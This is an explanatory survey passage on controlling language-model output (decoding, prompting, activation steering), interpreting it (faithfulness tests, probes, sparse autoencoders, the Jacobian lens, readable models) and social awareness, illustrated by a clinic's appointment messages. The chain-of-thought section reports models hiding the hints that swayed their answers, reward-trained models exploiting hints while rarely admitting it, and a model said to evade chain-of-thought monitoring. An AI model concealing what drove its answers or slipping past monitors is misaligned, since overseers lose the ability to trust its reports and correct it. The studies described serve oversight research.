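Control methods vary widely in speed. GPT-2 took 0.060 seconds per token alone and 0.095 with Krause and colleagues' guidance. It took 3.1 seconds with the method from *Plug and Play Language Models*, which adjusts the activations several times at every token. *DExperts* reports two to three times the decoding time of the base model. Model arithmetic reduces the extra computation by running some of the models only every few tokens, to check what the others have proposed. This cut a four-model formula from four model runs per token to 1.44.

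All of this work predates 2025 and used models that are now outdated, but its formulas are still used. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) contrasts predictions to control how strongly a system prompt (the deployer's standing instruction) affects the output. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) changes next-token scores to keep text at an elementary, intermediate or advanced reading level without training. Both models it tested were most accurate at the advanced level, although a clinic would mostly want elementary text.

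Guided decoding requires reading and changing the model's next-token probabilities. A deployer that rents a model can do this only as far as the provider allows.

### Rules that a program can enforce

Some conditions can be enforced without an estimate. If a program can tell from the unfinished text that a word would break the rule, it can set that word's probability to zero and rescale the rest. The same method can enforce a whole format by using a grammar, which is a formal description of the permitted texts. At each step, the program allows only tokens that can still lead to a permitted text.

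Yang and Klein call such conditions "prefix-checkable". They mention Hafez, a poetry system that enforced metre and rhyme this way and could have scored 100 per cent on their couplets. They did not build on this approach because many attributes, such as formality and topic, cannot be checked word by word. Warmth cannot be checked this way either, but the new date of an operation can. The clinic can require the words "Your operation is now on" and allow only the date in its appointment records to follow them. The message will then contain the right date, even if the model assigns it a low probability.

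Constrained decoding guarantees permitted output, but it can push the model into wording that it would rarely have chosen, because it checks whether a permitted ending exists but not how likely that ending is. Suppose the grammar permits two sentences, "Your operation is now on 14 May" and "The new date is 14 May". The model starts with "Your" 90 per cent of the time, but then completes the permitted sentence only 1 per cent of the time. It starts with "The" 10 per cent of the time, and then completes the permitted sentence 50 per cent of the time. The grammar allows both first words, so constrained decoding leaves their probabilities at 90 and 10 per cent. Bayes' rule would take the likelihood of each ending into account, giving weights of 0.009 and 0.05, or about 15 and 85 per cent.

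### Prompts

A prompt also conditions the output, and the model's training determines what effect the prompt has. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) notes that a prompt acts only through the opening context but can guide behaviour much later in the text.

Prompts are vague about degree, and they can backfire when they prohibit something. *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* warns that "do not mention cats" may make a model more likely to mention cats.

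Adding examples to the prompt often helps, up to a point. Xu and colleagues tested prompts with 0 to 16 examples. When the target was broad, the first few examples brought most of the gain. More examples helped less, and sometimes hurt, if the target was an exact word or phrase, perhaps because the model picked up accidental features of the examples.

### Activation steering

Activation steering adds a fixed direction to the model's activations. The usual recipe for that direction starts from pairs of answers, for instance warm and cold replies to the same patient. The developer runs the model on all of them, records the activations $h$ at a chosen layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

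$$v=\overline{h}_{\text{warm}}-\overline{h}_{\text{cold}}$$

This is the difference-of-means vector. While the model writes, the program adds it at the same layer, multiplied by the control strength $\alpha$:

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

In an example with two numbers per activation instead of thousands, if the warm answers average $(3,1)$ and the cold ones $(1,1)$, then $v=(2,0)$. With $\alpha=0.5$, adding $\alpha v$ changes an activation of $(0.5,4)$ to $(1.5,4)$. Only the first number, which separated warm from cold, changes. The later layers compute the next-token probabilities from the changed activation.

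Steering lets the deployer adjust how strongly an attribute is expressed, but less reliably than the weights in model arithmetic do. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) tested 50 behaviours, from personality traits to imitations of public figures, and found that the trait first grew and then faded as the steering strength increased. The distance between the two groups of activations did not predict whether steering would succeed. A clinic would have to find a good strength for each attribute by trial and error.

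Prompts also change activations, so prompting and steering can be compared by how they do so. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats prompting as a form of steering and finds that common steering methods do not reproduce its effects. A prompt shifts activations by different amounts at different tokens, whereas the steering strength $\alpha$ is the same for every token. The paper's method instead estimates a strength for each token from the activations. It outperformed existing steering methods and compared well with prompting on personas. Prompting did better on complex instructions, which a single direction could not represent.

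### Prompting and steering compared

The most detailed comparison is SteerEval, which Xu and colleagues published in March 2026. It covers three domains (personality, sentiment and features of language), each at three levels of detail. For enthusiasm, the target is high enthusiasm at the coarsest level, celebratory emphasis at the middle level and the word "hooray" at the finest. Each domain has eight targets at each level, and each target has 70 question-and-answer sets for building the control and 30 for testing it. GPT-4.1-mini gave every reply three scores from 0 to 4, for expressing the target, following the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low.

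The three models were Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives Gemma's scores averaged over the three domains. PCA and RePS are two other ways of finding a steering vector. PCA takes the main direction in which the activations vary, and RePS trains the vector on the paired answers.

| Method | Coarsest | Middle | Finest | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
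| Prompt, no examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 | 3.10 |
| Prompt, three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| Steering, difference of means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 | 1.98 |
| Steering, RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 | 2.56 |
| Steering, PCA | 1.78 | 1.49 | 0.07 | 1.11 |

In their discussion, Xu and colleagues say that the score for difference of means fell from 2.76 at the coarsest level to 0.07 at the finest. The table gives 3.00 and 0.09, which are the averages of the scores they print for each domain. The mismatch matters little for the fall, but it affects the comparison at the coarsest level, where the higher figure makes steering equal to prompting.

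At the finest level, steering with difference of means did no better than leaving the model unsteered. This is probably because it applies the same change at every token, which can alter the style of a whole reply but doesn't determine where a particular word should appear, whereas a prompt can name the word. The finest level is therefore close to the easiest case for prompting and the hardest for steering. A third of the targets are at this level, which is part of why an average over all three levels favours prompting. The middle level is the fairer test, and prompting led there by about 0.4 points.

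The other two models show the same pattern. Prompting with three examples averaged 3.24 on Qwen and 3.35 on Llama, while RePS averaged 2.18 and 2.22. The study's relevance to a clinic is limited because it tested one target at a time, in single replies, and a language model did all the scoring. Xu and colleagues chose the steering strength using only a few validation questions per target and don't claim to have tuned it perfectly.

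*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026), a broader test, supports the same conclusion. It compared 23 methods under matched conditions at two model sizes and weighed each method's effect against its side effects. Any activation steering method that had a stronger effect than prompting also did more damage.

### Published scores under equal conditions

Developers usually test their own control methods, each using different prompts and a different classifier. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2025) ran 12 systems on the same four sets of prompts, with three random seeds each, and averaged the scores of three classifiers for sentiment and topic. They chose from systems found in a September 2023 literature search, so the results cover an earlier generation of methods. For six systems, they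 could compare the new scores with the published ones, both given as the percentage of texts with the requested attribute.

| System | Condition | Published | Re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG (trained prefixes) | Sentiment | 99.7 | 91.6 |
| Prior CTG | Topic | 97.8 | 89.7 |
| DisCup (trained prompts) | Sentiment | 94.3 | 92.2 |
| DExperts | Sentiment | 95.4 | 50.5 |
| BOLT (trained adjustments to token scores) | Sentiment | 80.1 | 64.9 |
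| Plug and Play | Sentiment | 78.8 | 82.2 |
| CAT-PAW (guidance of varying strength) | Sentiment | 52.1 | 65.2 |
| CAT-PAW | Topic | 49.1 | 76.5 |

Five of the new scores were lower than the published ones and three were higher. The correlation between the two sets was only 0.31, and Lorandi and Belz conclude that published claims may substantially misrepresent what the systems can do.

That conclusion depends heavily on DExperts. Its score of 50.5 per cent is about chance for two possible sentiments, and the paper does not explain the drop. Multi CTG also scored almost exactly at chance, getting the sentiment right 50.1 per cent of the time, the topic (one of four) 24.9 per cent and both together 12.5 per cent. Even weak control would normally raise scores above chance, so these results suggest that the requested attribute never reached the model, perhaps because of how the researchers ran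 the code. Without DExperts, the correlation over the remaining seven pairs rises to about 0.74. The published scores may be inflated, but they are more informative than the headline figure implies.

The comparison also changed the ranking, although the order on sentiment depends on which classifiers are used and how their results are combined. Prior CTG came first on sentiment with 92.6 per cent over all prompts, just ahead of DisCup with 91.5 and GeDi with 91.2. Two of the three classifiers scored GeDi above Prior CTG, while the third, which came from Prior CTG's own developers, scored it well below. If the three classifiers vote instead, GeDi leads with 97.4 per cent. On topic, Prior CTG and GeDi both reached about 84 per cent, compared with 41 for CTRL.

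Lorandi and Belz also prompted two general chat models, and the results seem to contradict SteerEval's. They conclude that specialised methods consistently beat prompting. Llama-2-70B, prompted without examples, was close behind on sentiment with 90.7 per cent, but it reached only 55.6 per cent on topic. It included all four required keywords 27.6 per cent of the time, while C BART, which edits a sentence around its keywords, always included them all. Examples in the prompt made Llama-2 worse on all of these tests, whereas in SteerEval they usually helped.

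Part of the difference is age, since both chat models date from 2023. The tasks also differ. The older systems continue a text on one of a few topics they were trained for, while the models in SteerEval answer questions in a manner described to them. A specialised method still makes sense for a narrow condition that never changes, especially where memory is limited, because Prior CTG needed 6.6 gigabytes and Llama-2-70B needed 138. A method that requires new training for each attribute is a poor fit for a deployer whose conditions change every month, even if it scores a few points higher.

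### Larger models

None of these comparisons included a frontier model. The models in SteerEval are small, and most of the specialised systems run on versions of GPT-2. The limited evidence about the effect of size comes from trends among small models. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) controlled the topic, sentiment and readability of summaries. Steering was stronger than prompting on the smaller models and level with it on the larger ones, because prompting gained more from size. If that trend continues, prompting should do even better relative to steering on the largest models, but the study did not test them.

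Larger models do not always give better control either. In *GenCtrl*, which tested models with up to 14 billion parameters, the match between requested and produced formality stopped improving at about four billion. GPT-5.2 was among the models that failed to match stated percentages in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Larger models may understand instructions better without meeting numerical targets more precisely.

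A clinic that rents its model cannot access the activations, so it has to use prompting instead of steering. It can still combine prompting with other methods. A prompt with a few good examples sets the tone, a program inserts the date from the appointment records, and a readability check rejects drafts that are too hard to read. If the prompt raises the share of drafts that pass from 30 to 80 per cent, the clinic needs an average of 1.25 drafts per message instead of 3.3.

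## What it means to interpret generated text, and how it is done

A clinic whose messages are at the right reading level may still want to know why a particular message was worded as it was. Suppose a patient called Lan Nguyen receives this: "Your knee operation is now on 14 May. We are sorry for the change." A staff member asks the assistant why the wording is so simple, and it answers that medical topics call for plain words. Suppose also that the real cause was the patient's name, and that a patient called Margaret Hughes would have received longer sentences and harder words. The assistant's explanation is then plausible, since a careful human writer might give the same reason, but it is unfaithful because it does not describe what produced the text.

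### Testing an explanation

Staff can find this problem by changing only the name in the prompt and comparing many messages, since the wording varies from one to the next. Suppose they generate 200 messages for each name, and "arthroplasty" appears in 10 per cent of those to Lan Nguyen and 30 per cent of those to Margaret Hughes. The standard error of the difference is about 4 percentage points, so a 20-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Two names can also differ in length or rarity, so staff should repeat the test with several names of each kind.

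The staff can test the reason the assistant gave in the same way. If they change the subject from surgery to parking and the wording stays just as simple, the medical topic was not the cause. If changing the subject affects the wording and so does changing the name, the assistant gave a real cause but left out another. An incomplete explanation can be as misleading as a false one, since the staff would conclude that every surgical patient gets the same wording.

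Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give a formal version of this test. They consider explanations that credit parts of the input, or parts of the model, with some of a token's score (the number that the model converts into a probability). Such an explanation is faithful if it meets two conditions. Its credits must predict what happens when someone intervenes, to within a tolerance $\xi$:

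$$|\Delta-\hat{\Delta}|\le\xi$$

Here $\hat{\Delta}$ is the change in score predicted by the explanation, and $\Delta$ is the actual change. If the explanation attributes 1.5 points of the score for "operation" to the name, and removing the name lowers the score by 1.4, the error is 0.1. The edited prompt must also resemble text covered by the model's training. A prompt that begins "Dear ," is unusual, so the score may change because of the gap rather than the missing information. Substituting another ordinary name avoids this problem.

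A name swap shows that the name mattered in these messages, but not how. The model might infer the patient's first language or age from the name, or it might have learned from its training data that certain names tend to appear in simple letters. These possibilities lead to different predictions for other patients. To understand the mechanism, the clinic would have to know the model's internal steps from name to wording well enough to predict the result for untested names and messages.

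### Explanations in words

The chain of thought looks like better evidence of how a model reached its answer than an explanation requested afterwards, because it comes before the answer and can affect it. But the answer may also depend on something in the prompt that does not appear in the chain.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often this happens by planting hints. Young (2026) describes their experiment in *Lie to Me* and repeats it on other models. The tester asks the model a multiple-choice question twice, first without a hint and then with one pointing to a particular answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", picking the letter at random from the options the model did not choose the first time. The test counts only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer,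 because the hint probably caused the switch. The score is the share of those cases in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint, including an opinion to agree with, a visual pattern and unethically obtained information. When a hint influenced its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged this in its chain of thought 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Chains that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so longer chains were no more trustworthy. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, they acknowledged doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. These percentages cover only questions on which a hint changed the answer, so they do not mean that most chains of thought are false.

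Young gave 498 questions to 12 models with published parameters, asking each question once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint. The hints influenced the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29 per cent of the runs that included one. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. Models least often acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency, at 35.5 per cent, and hints that invited sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy), at 53.9 per cent.

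Exact rates depend on how the researcher scores the chains. In related work, Young applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For sycophancy hints, agreement between methods fell as low as 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best and worst models differ by much more than 12.9 points, but a gap of a few points between two models means little.

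A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it, but a keyword count cannot establish this, because final answers are usually shorter and have less room for such details. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will miss most of the acknowledgements. Acknowledgement also varies with the kind of hint. In a study by Cornish and Rogers that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

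*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because it may describe real steps in the reasoning but omit one influence on them. A chain can also mention a hint that had no effect. These are fair objections to treating the hint score as a general measure of faithfulness. They are less reassuring for the clinic, because the omitted influence could be the one it is looking for, such as the patient's name.

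Researchers can also edit the chain. Lanham and colleagues, whose work Young summarises, cut chains short and inserted mistakes into them. If the answer stays the same, the model was not relying on the part they changed. Answers depended on the chain much more in some tasks than in others, so a chain that matters for arithmetic may have little effect on the answer to an easier question.

Developers also read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour, which can work even when the chains are incomplete. In September 2026, however, OpenAI said that its new model GPT-6 Astra could evade such monitoring. Most of the evidence came from tests that instructed the model to do so. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quoted the model card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models.

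### Probes

Anyone who can run a model can examine its activations instead of relying on its words. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from them. Suppose the clinic's engineers want to know whether the model registers that a name is Vietnamese. They collect prompts with Vietnamese and other names, label them $y=1$ or $y=0$, and record the activation $h$ at a chosen layer and token. The probe computes a probability

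$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

and the engineers adjust $w$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss over the $N$ prompts:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\right]$$

The language model's parameters do not change. The engineers then have to test the probe on new prompts, because a probe trained on activations of 4,096 numbers each can usually fit a few hundred training prompts perfectly, even with random labels.

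A probe's high accuracy on new prompts shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. For example, an activation might consist of two numbers, $h_1$ for the reading level and $h_2$, which is 1 if the name is Vietnamese and −1 otherwise. If the later layers give "operation" a score of $2h_1$, a probe can read the kind of name from $h_2$ with perfect accuracy, yet changing $h_2$ has no effect on the score. Madsen and colleagues cite research in which probes found features that real models encoded but did not use. The clinic's prompt contains the patient's name, so a probe will almost certainly find traces of it whether or not the name affects the wording.

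### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what its builder thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set, often many times larger than the number of values in the activation. An encoder computes how strongly each direction is present, and a decoder adds the directions back together:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat{h}=W_d f+b_d$$

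The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most entries of $f$ can be exactly zero. In the classic version, training minimises the following loss over a very large number of activations:

$$\|h-\hat{h}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i|f_i|$$

The first part measures how badly the sum reproduces the activation. The second penalises the total strength of the directions, which pushes the autoencoder to use few of them. Developers usually fix the length of each direction too, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

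Suppose one way of rewriting an activation uses 3 directions with a total strength of 5 and has a squared error of 1.0, while another uses 40 directions with a total strength of 12 and has a squared error of 0.2. At $\lambda=0.1$ the losses are 1.5 and 1.4, so training favours the version with 40 directions. At $\lambda=0.2$ the losses are 2.0 and 2.6, so training favours the version with 3. The number of directions people have to interpret therefore depends partly on $\lambda$, which the developer chooses.

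Researchers name a direction by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. They have found many, including directions for the Golden Gate Bridge and for emotional states. But the autoencoder's training loss doesn't measure whether a direction matches a human concept or affects the model's output, so a direction can have a convincing name and no effect on the answer. Madsen and colleagues report that autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different sets of directions. They also cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which random baselines matched fully trained autoencoders on some standard tests. Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which develops an alternative to these tools, but the results they cite came from other researchers.

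To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change it inside the model and see whether the output changes accordingly. They can remove the direction that represents the property, add it (activation steering), or exchange it for another. Adding a direction gives the weakest evidence, because a large enough addition can alter the text even if the model does not normally use that direction. An exchange is closer to replacing the patient's name, since it substitutes one ordinary value for another.

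### Words a model is ready to produce

In July 2026, Anthropic published a large set of such experiments on its own models. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for directions that make a model ready to produce a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. They find these directions with a tool called the Jacobian lens. A small change to the activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ shifts the final layer's activations at that token and every later one. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes these shifts. Averaging it over token positions and 1,000 prompts gives one matrix for each layer:

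$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones this activation tends to make the model produce. Averaging over prompts filters out effects specific to one prompt.

Gurnee and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. In the model's middle layers, the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activations contained and swapped the two amounts, leaving the rest unchanged. For example, an activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would end up with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". The model's answer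 changed from 8 to 6.

The same exchange, repeated on 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate step, produced the matching answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Exchanging the intermediate concepts worked in earlier layers than exchanging the answers did. This suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer, rather than that the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8".

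Another experiment measured how much of what a probe detects affects the model's answer. On 90 questions of the same type, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for the intermediate concept without using the lens. They split the probe's direction into a part made up of at most 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer 61 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. When they also held the relevant lens directions at their original values, the remainder's effect fell to 6 per cent. Most of what the probe detected therefore had little effect on the answer by itself.

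The same information can also matter for one task and not for another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages in languages such as Spanish and set it four kinds of task. For a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" at similar rates in all four. They then exchanged the "Spanish" and "French" directions:

| Task | Original answer | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
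| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway | Yes | Yes |

The model needs information about the passage's language to continue it, but it seems to get that information from somewhere other than the direction the lens reads. Someone who relied on the readout alone would have concluded that the word "Spanish" played the same role in all four tasks.

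These experiments also offer some evidence about mechanisms. If several later operations use the same direction, a single exchange should alter all of them. When Gurnee and colleagues exchanged "France" for "China", the model answered questions about France's capital, language and continent with China's. But over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the exchange worked only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It was most reliable for countries and worked poorly for number words, so the mechanism covers some kinds of concept much better than others.

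Removing the strongest lens directions at each token also affected some tasks much more than others. Under the heaviest version, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on questions with an intermediate step fell to nearly zero, while its results on sentiment classification and multiple-choice knowledge questions barely changed. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, probably because the written steps carried intermediate results that it would otherwise have had to keep in its activations. A chain of thought can therefore help produce an answer and still omit things that influenced it.

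If the lens showed "foreign" while the assistant was writing to Lan Nguyen, staff would have a specific suspicion to test by exchange. Finding nothing would be less informative, because adjusting vocabulary to the reader may be so routine for a model that it bypasses these directions, as continuing a Spanish passage did. The lens also detects only concepts with single-token names, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues give similar reasons for not claiming that the lens is sufficient for monitoring a model.

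A clinic that pays to use Claude has no access to its activations, so it could try the lens only on a model with published parameters. *J-Space*, an explanatory article on Hugging Face, does this with a small example.

### Models built to be readable

Some researchers build models whose calculations people can follow from the start, instead of analysing an ordinary model after training. An early attempt at this is the Backpack model, which Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Backpack Language Models*. It gives each word in its vocabulary several fixed lists of numbers, called sense vectors. For "operation", one vector might favour words about surgery and another words about the army. The context decides only how much weight each vector gets. As *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) sets out, the model adds up the weighted vectors,

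$$o=\sum_{j}\sum_{\ell}\alpha_{\ell j}\,C(x_j)_\ell$$

where $C(x_j)_\ell$ is sense vector $\ell$ of the word at position $j$ and $\alpha_{\ell j}$ is its weight. Each possible next token gets a score that depends linearly on $o$, so the score is also a sum with one term for each sense of each earlier word. If the surgical sense of "operation" has a weight of 0.6 and would contribute 3 points to "surgeon" at full weight, it contributes 1.8.

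Hewitt and colleagues used this structure to trace a source of gender bias to a particular sense vector, which they could then suppress everywhere. Their Backpack needed 170 million parameters to match the loss of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, about 37 per cent more. Both models are tiny by current standards, so this result is weak evidence of how many extra parameters a large Backpack would need. The sum also doesn't explain why the context gave a sense its weight, because a separate part of the network computes the weights.

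*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) uses named concepts instead of word senses. Each unit in the layer just before the model's output learns to detect one human-chosen concept. The units contribute linearly to the token scores, so a user can see how much each concept added and correct a unit that is wrong. Earlier models of this type could only classify, but this one can also generate text.

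Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs described in August 2026, applies this idea on a much larger scale. It has eight billion parameters and 33,732 named concepts, including about 80 for tone and 38 for references to demographic groups. For each token, it splits the top layer's activation $h$ into three parts,

$$h=\hat{k}+\hat{u}+\varepsilon$$

where $\hat{k}$ is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts, $\hat{u}$ is the same for a set of unnamed concepts that the model finds during training, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. Because the output step is linear, every token's score splits in the same way. Suppose the named concepts "plain wording" and "orthopaedic surgery" contribute 1.6 and 0.5 points to the score for "operation", the unnamed concepts contribute 0.6, and the remainder 0.3. The score is 3.0, and taking out "plain wording" while leaving the other parts fixed lowers it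 to 1.4.

The split is always exact because $\varepsilon$ is defined as the remainder after the concepts are accounted for, so it would be exact even if the concepts were meaningless. Training makes the split informative. It rewards the model for detecting the named concepts in text that an automatic annotator has labelled, keeps the named and unnamed parts from overlapping, and sometimes drops the remainder so that the model learns not to depend on it.

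Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6 per cent of Steerling's token scores, measured by the size of the contributions. This figure includes about 101,000 unnamed concepts, three times the number of named ones. The share from concepts that people can read by name is therefore smaller, possibly much smaller.

The names may be imperfect too. When people saw only the words most associated with a concept in the training text, they judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55 per cent of their responses. In a later blind test on 34 concepts, Guide Labs' labels scored 3.98 out of 5 for fit, compared with 3.50 for labels written by people. Both tests covered words from the training text, not the directions inside the model. For the directions, a language model compared each label with the tokens its direction promotes and gave an average score of 3.77 out of 5.

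Even a good label can be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Removing the concept would change the score by exactly the predicted amount, but the label would describe only part of what was removed. In the clinic's case, a concept labelled "plain wording" could also carry information about the patient's background.

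According to Madsen and colleagues, Steerling comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. This gap doesn't show how much performance Steerling loses by being readable, because the other models' extra computing power explains some of it. Steerling is also a diffusion model, which fills in hidden tokens in blocks of 64 instead of always writing the next one.

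Madsen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by adding the concept layer to otherwise identical models, both diffusion models and ordinary next-token models. They concluded that the layer imposes a small penalty that stays fixed as models grow. The layer's share of parameters does shrink quickly, from about 89 per cent in a model with 10 million parameters to 4 per cent in Steerling. The conclusion about quality is less certain because it relies on extrapolating from small models, and the layer handicaps the smallest of them. Their best fit predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, but the actual loss was slightly worse, at 2.72.

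Madsen and colleagues also tried to make the prediction fully readable by leaving out the remainder $\varepsilon$, which would force the entire prediction through the concepts. This reduced capability more, and the drop was large enough that they kept the remainder.

Steerling can also retrieve passages from its training data that resemble an output. Madsen and colleagues stress that this measures similarity, not influence, so a passage that resembles the clinic's message may not have influenced it. They mention another 2026 model, PRISM, which builds the link to training examples into a layer of the model instead of searching for similar passages afterwards.

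Unlike an ordinary model, Steerling is trained with tokens constantly hidden, so staff can measure the effect of the patient's name by comparing it with a blank without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input. The concept scores would also show whether "plain wording" or a demographic concept had raised the probability of the simpler words. However, an ordinary network computes how active each concept is, and the scores do not explain that step. If "plain wording" were more active for Lan Nguyen than for Margaret Hughes, staff would know which concept the name had affected but not how.

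## What social awareness means, and whose norms it follows

If the clinic's staff found that a patient's name had led to simpler wording in her message, they would still have to decide whether that was a fault. Lan Nguyen might prefer short sentences, or she might be a retired surgeon who finds them patronising. To decide how to write to her, the staff need some idea of what suits a reader and a situation, which is the subject of research on social awareness.

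### The definition and its three parts

Yang and colleagues (*Computational Linguistics*, June 2025) use the term "socially aware language technologies" for research and development that treats language as part of social life. This work aims to build systems that understand and respond to social signals, both in language and in the surroundings. The term describes a field of research, but a system can also be called socially aware if it is aware of social factors, contexts and dynamics, and of their implications for the wider social environment.

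The definition has three parts. Social factors are the features of a situation that shape how people use language, such as who is writing to whom. Interaction is the exchange between people and the system, including the norms, trust and power involved. Implication is the system's effect on society, good or bad. Yang and colleagues draw these as nested circles, with social factors in the middle, and note that the parts overlap.

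The clinic's assistant could fail on any of them. Writing "arthroplasty" to someone who doesn't know the word ignores a social factor. If a patient replies "No rush, I love waiting" and the assistant answers "Glad to hear it!", it has missed the sarcasm and the interaction has gone wrong. If patients with foreign names get vaguer messages and miss more operations as a result, the implication is harmful, even though no single message would reveal the harm.

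Implication doesn't fit well as a property of a system. Yang and colleagues include misinformation and job losses in it, and an assistant rescheduling a knee operation can hardly take job losses into account. Most of that responsibility falls on the developer and the deployer. But a model can take into account the likely effects of its own reply, and Yang and colleagues give work on safe responses to prompts as an early example.

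Unlike the formula for controllability, this definition doesn't come with a test. A clinic could make one by keeping the news the same and changing one feature of the situation. The wording should probably change if the reader is the patient's doctor, but not if the patient's surname is Nguyen instead of Hughes. But the definition doesn't specify which differences should matter.

### Seven social factors in one message

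The list of social factors comes from *The Importance of Modeling Social Factors of Language* (Hovy and Yang, 2021), which names seven and draws partly on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. Grice held that people cooperate by following four maxims: be truthful, be as informative as necessary, be relevant, and be clear. When a speaker visibly breaks a maxim, listeners look for another meaning, which is how they recognise sarcasm.

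The clinic's first message, about a deferred "elective arthroplasty", was truthful but left out the new date, so the patient could reasonably infer that the clinic had none to offer. The table applies the seven factors to the message.

| Factor | In this case | What it asks of the message |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | The clinic, writing through an assistant | Sound like the clinic, not like the surgeon or a friend |
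| Receiver | A patient without medical training | Say "knee operation" |
| Social relation | She depends on the clinic, which is letting her down | Apologise, and offer to sort out any problem |
| Context | Two days' notice, on a phone that others may see | Put the change first and leave out medical details |
| Social norms | Clinics keep the health of their staff private | Don't mention that the surgeon is ill |
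| Culture and ideology | Forms of address and politeness vary | Choose between "Margaret" and "Ms Hughes" |
| Communicative goal | She must stay at home on Thursday and make new plans | Give one clear date and a way to change it |

A message that takes account of all seven might read:

> Dear Ms Hughes, we are sorry, but we have to move your knee operation from this Thursday to Thursday 14 May, because your surgeon is unavailable. If the new date is a problem, you can reply to this message and we will find another.

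These factors can conflict. The patient would like to know why the operation has moved, but the surgeon has a claim to privacy, so the word "unavailable" is a compromise. General rules are also unreliable because norms vary between cultures. Hovy and Yang note that North Americans commonly say "please" even to close friends, while in Arabic-speaking cultures this can seem awkward or rude. An instruction to add "please" to every request would therefore make some messages less polite.

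Hovy and Yang's paper predates current chat assistants, so its account of what systems get wrong is partly out of date. The factors it describes are features of human communication and are less dated. Hovy and Yang expect speaker and receiver to matter in most applications, but say norms and culture need more research before developers can build them into particular products.

### Personalisation, theory of mind, politeness and harmlessness

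Social awareness overlaps with several more familiar goals, including personalisation. Yang and colleagues distinguish the two because personalisation adapts a system to one individual, while social awareness also covers groups and the wider setting. Suppose a patient once told the assistant about a past addiction. A personalised message might mention it to explain a change in her painkillers, and her family might read that on a shared phone. The message would suit her history but not the setting. Conversely, the message to Ms Hughes suits her situation without using anything about her personality or habits.

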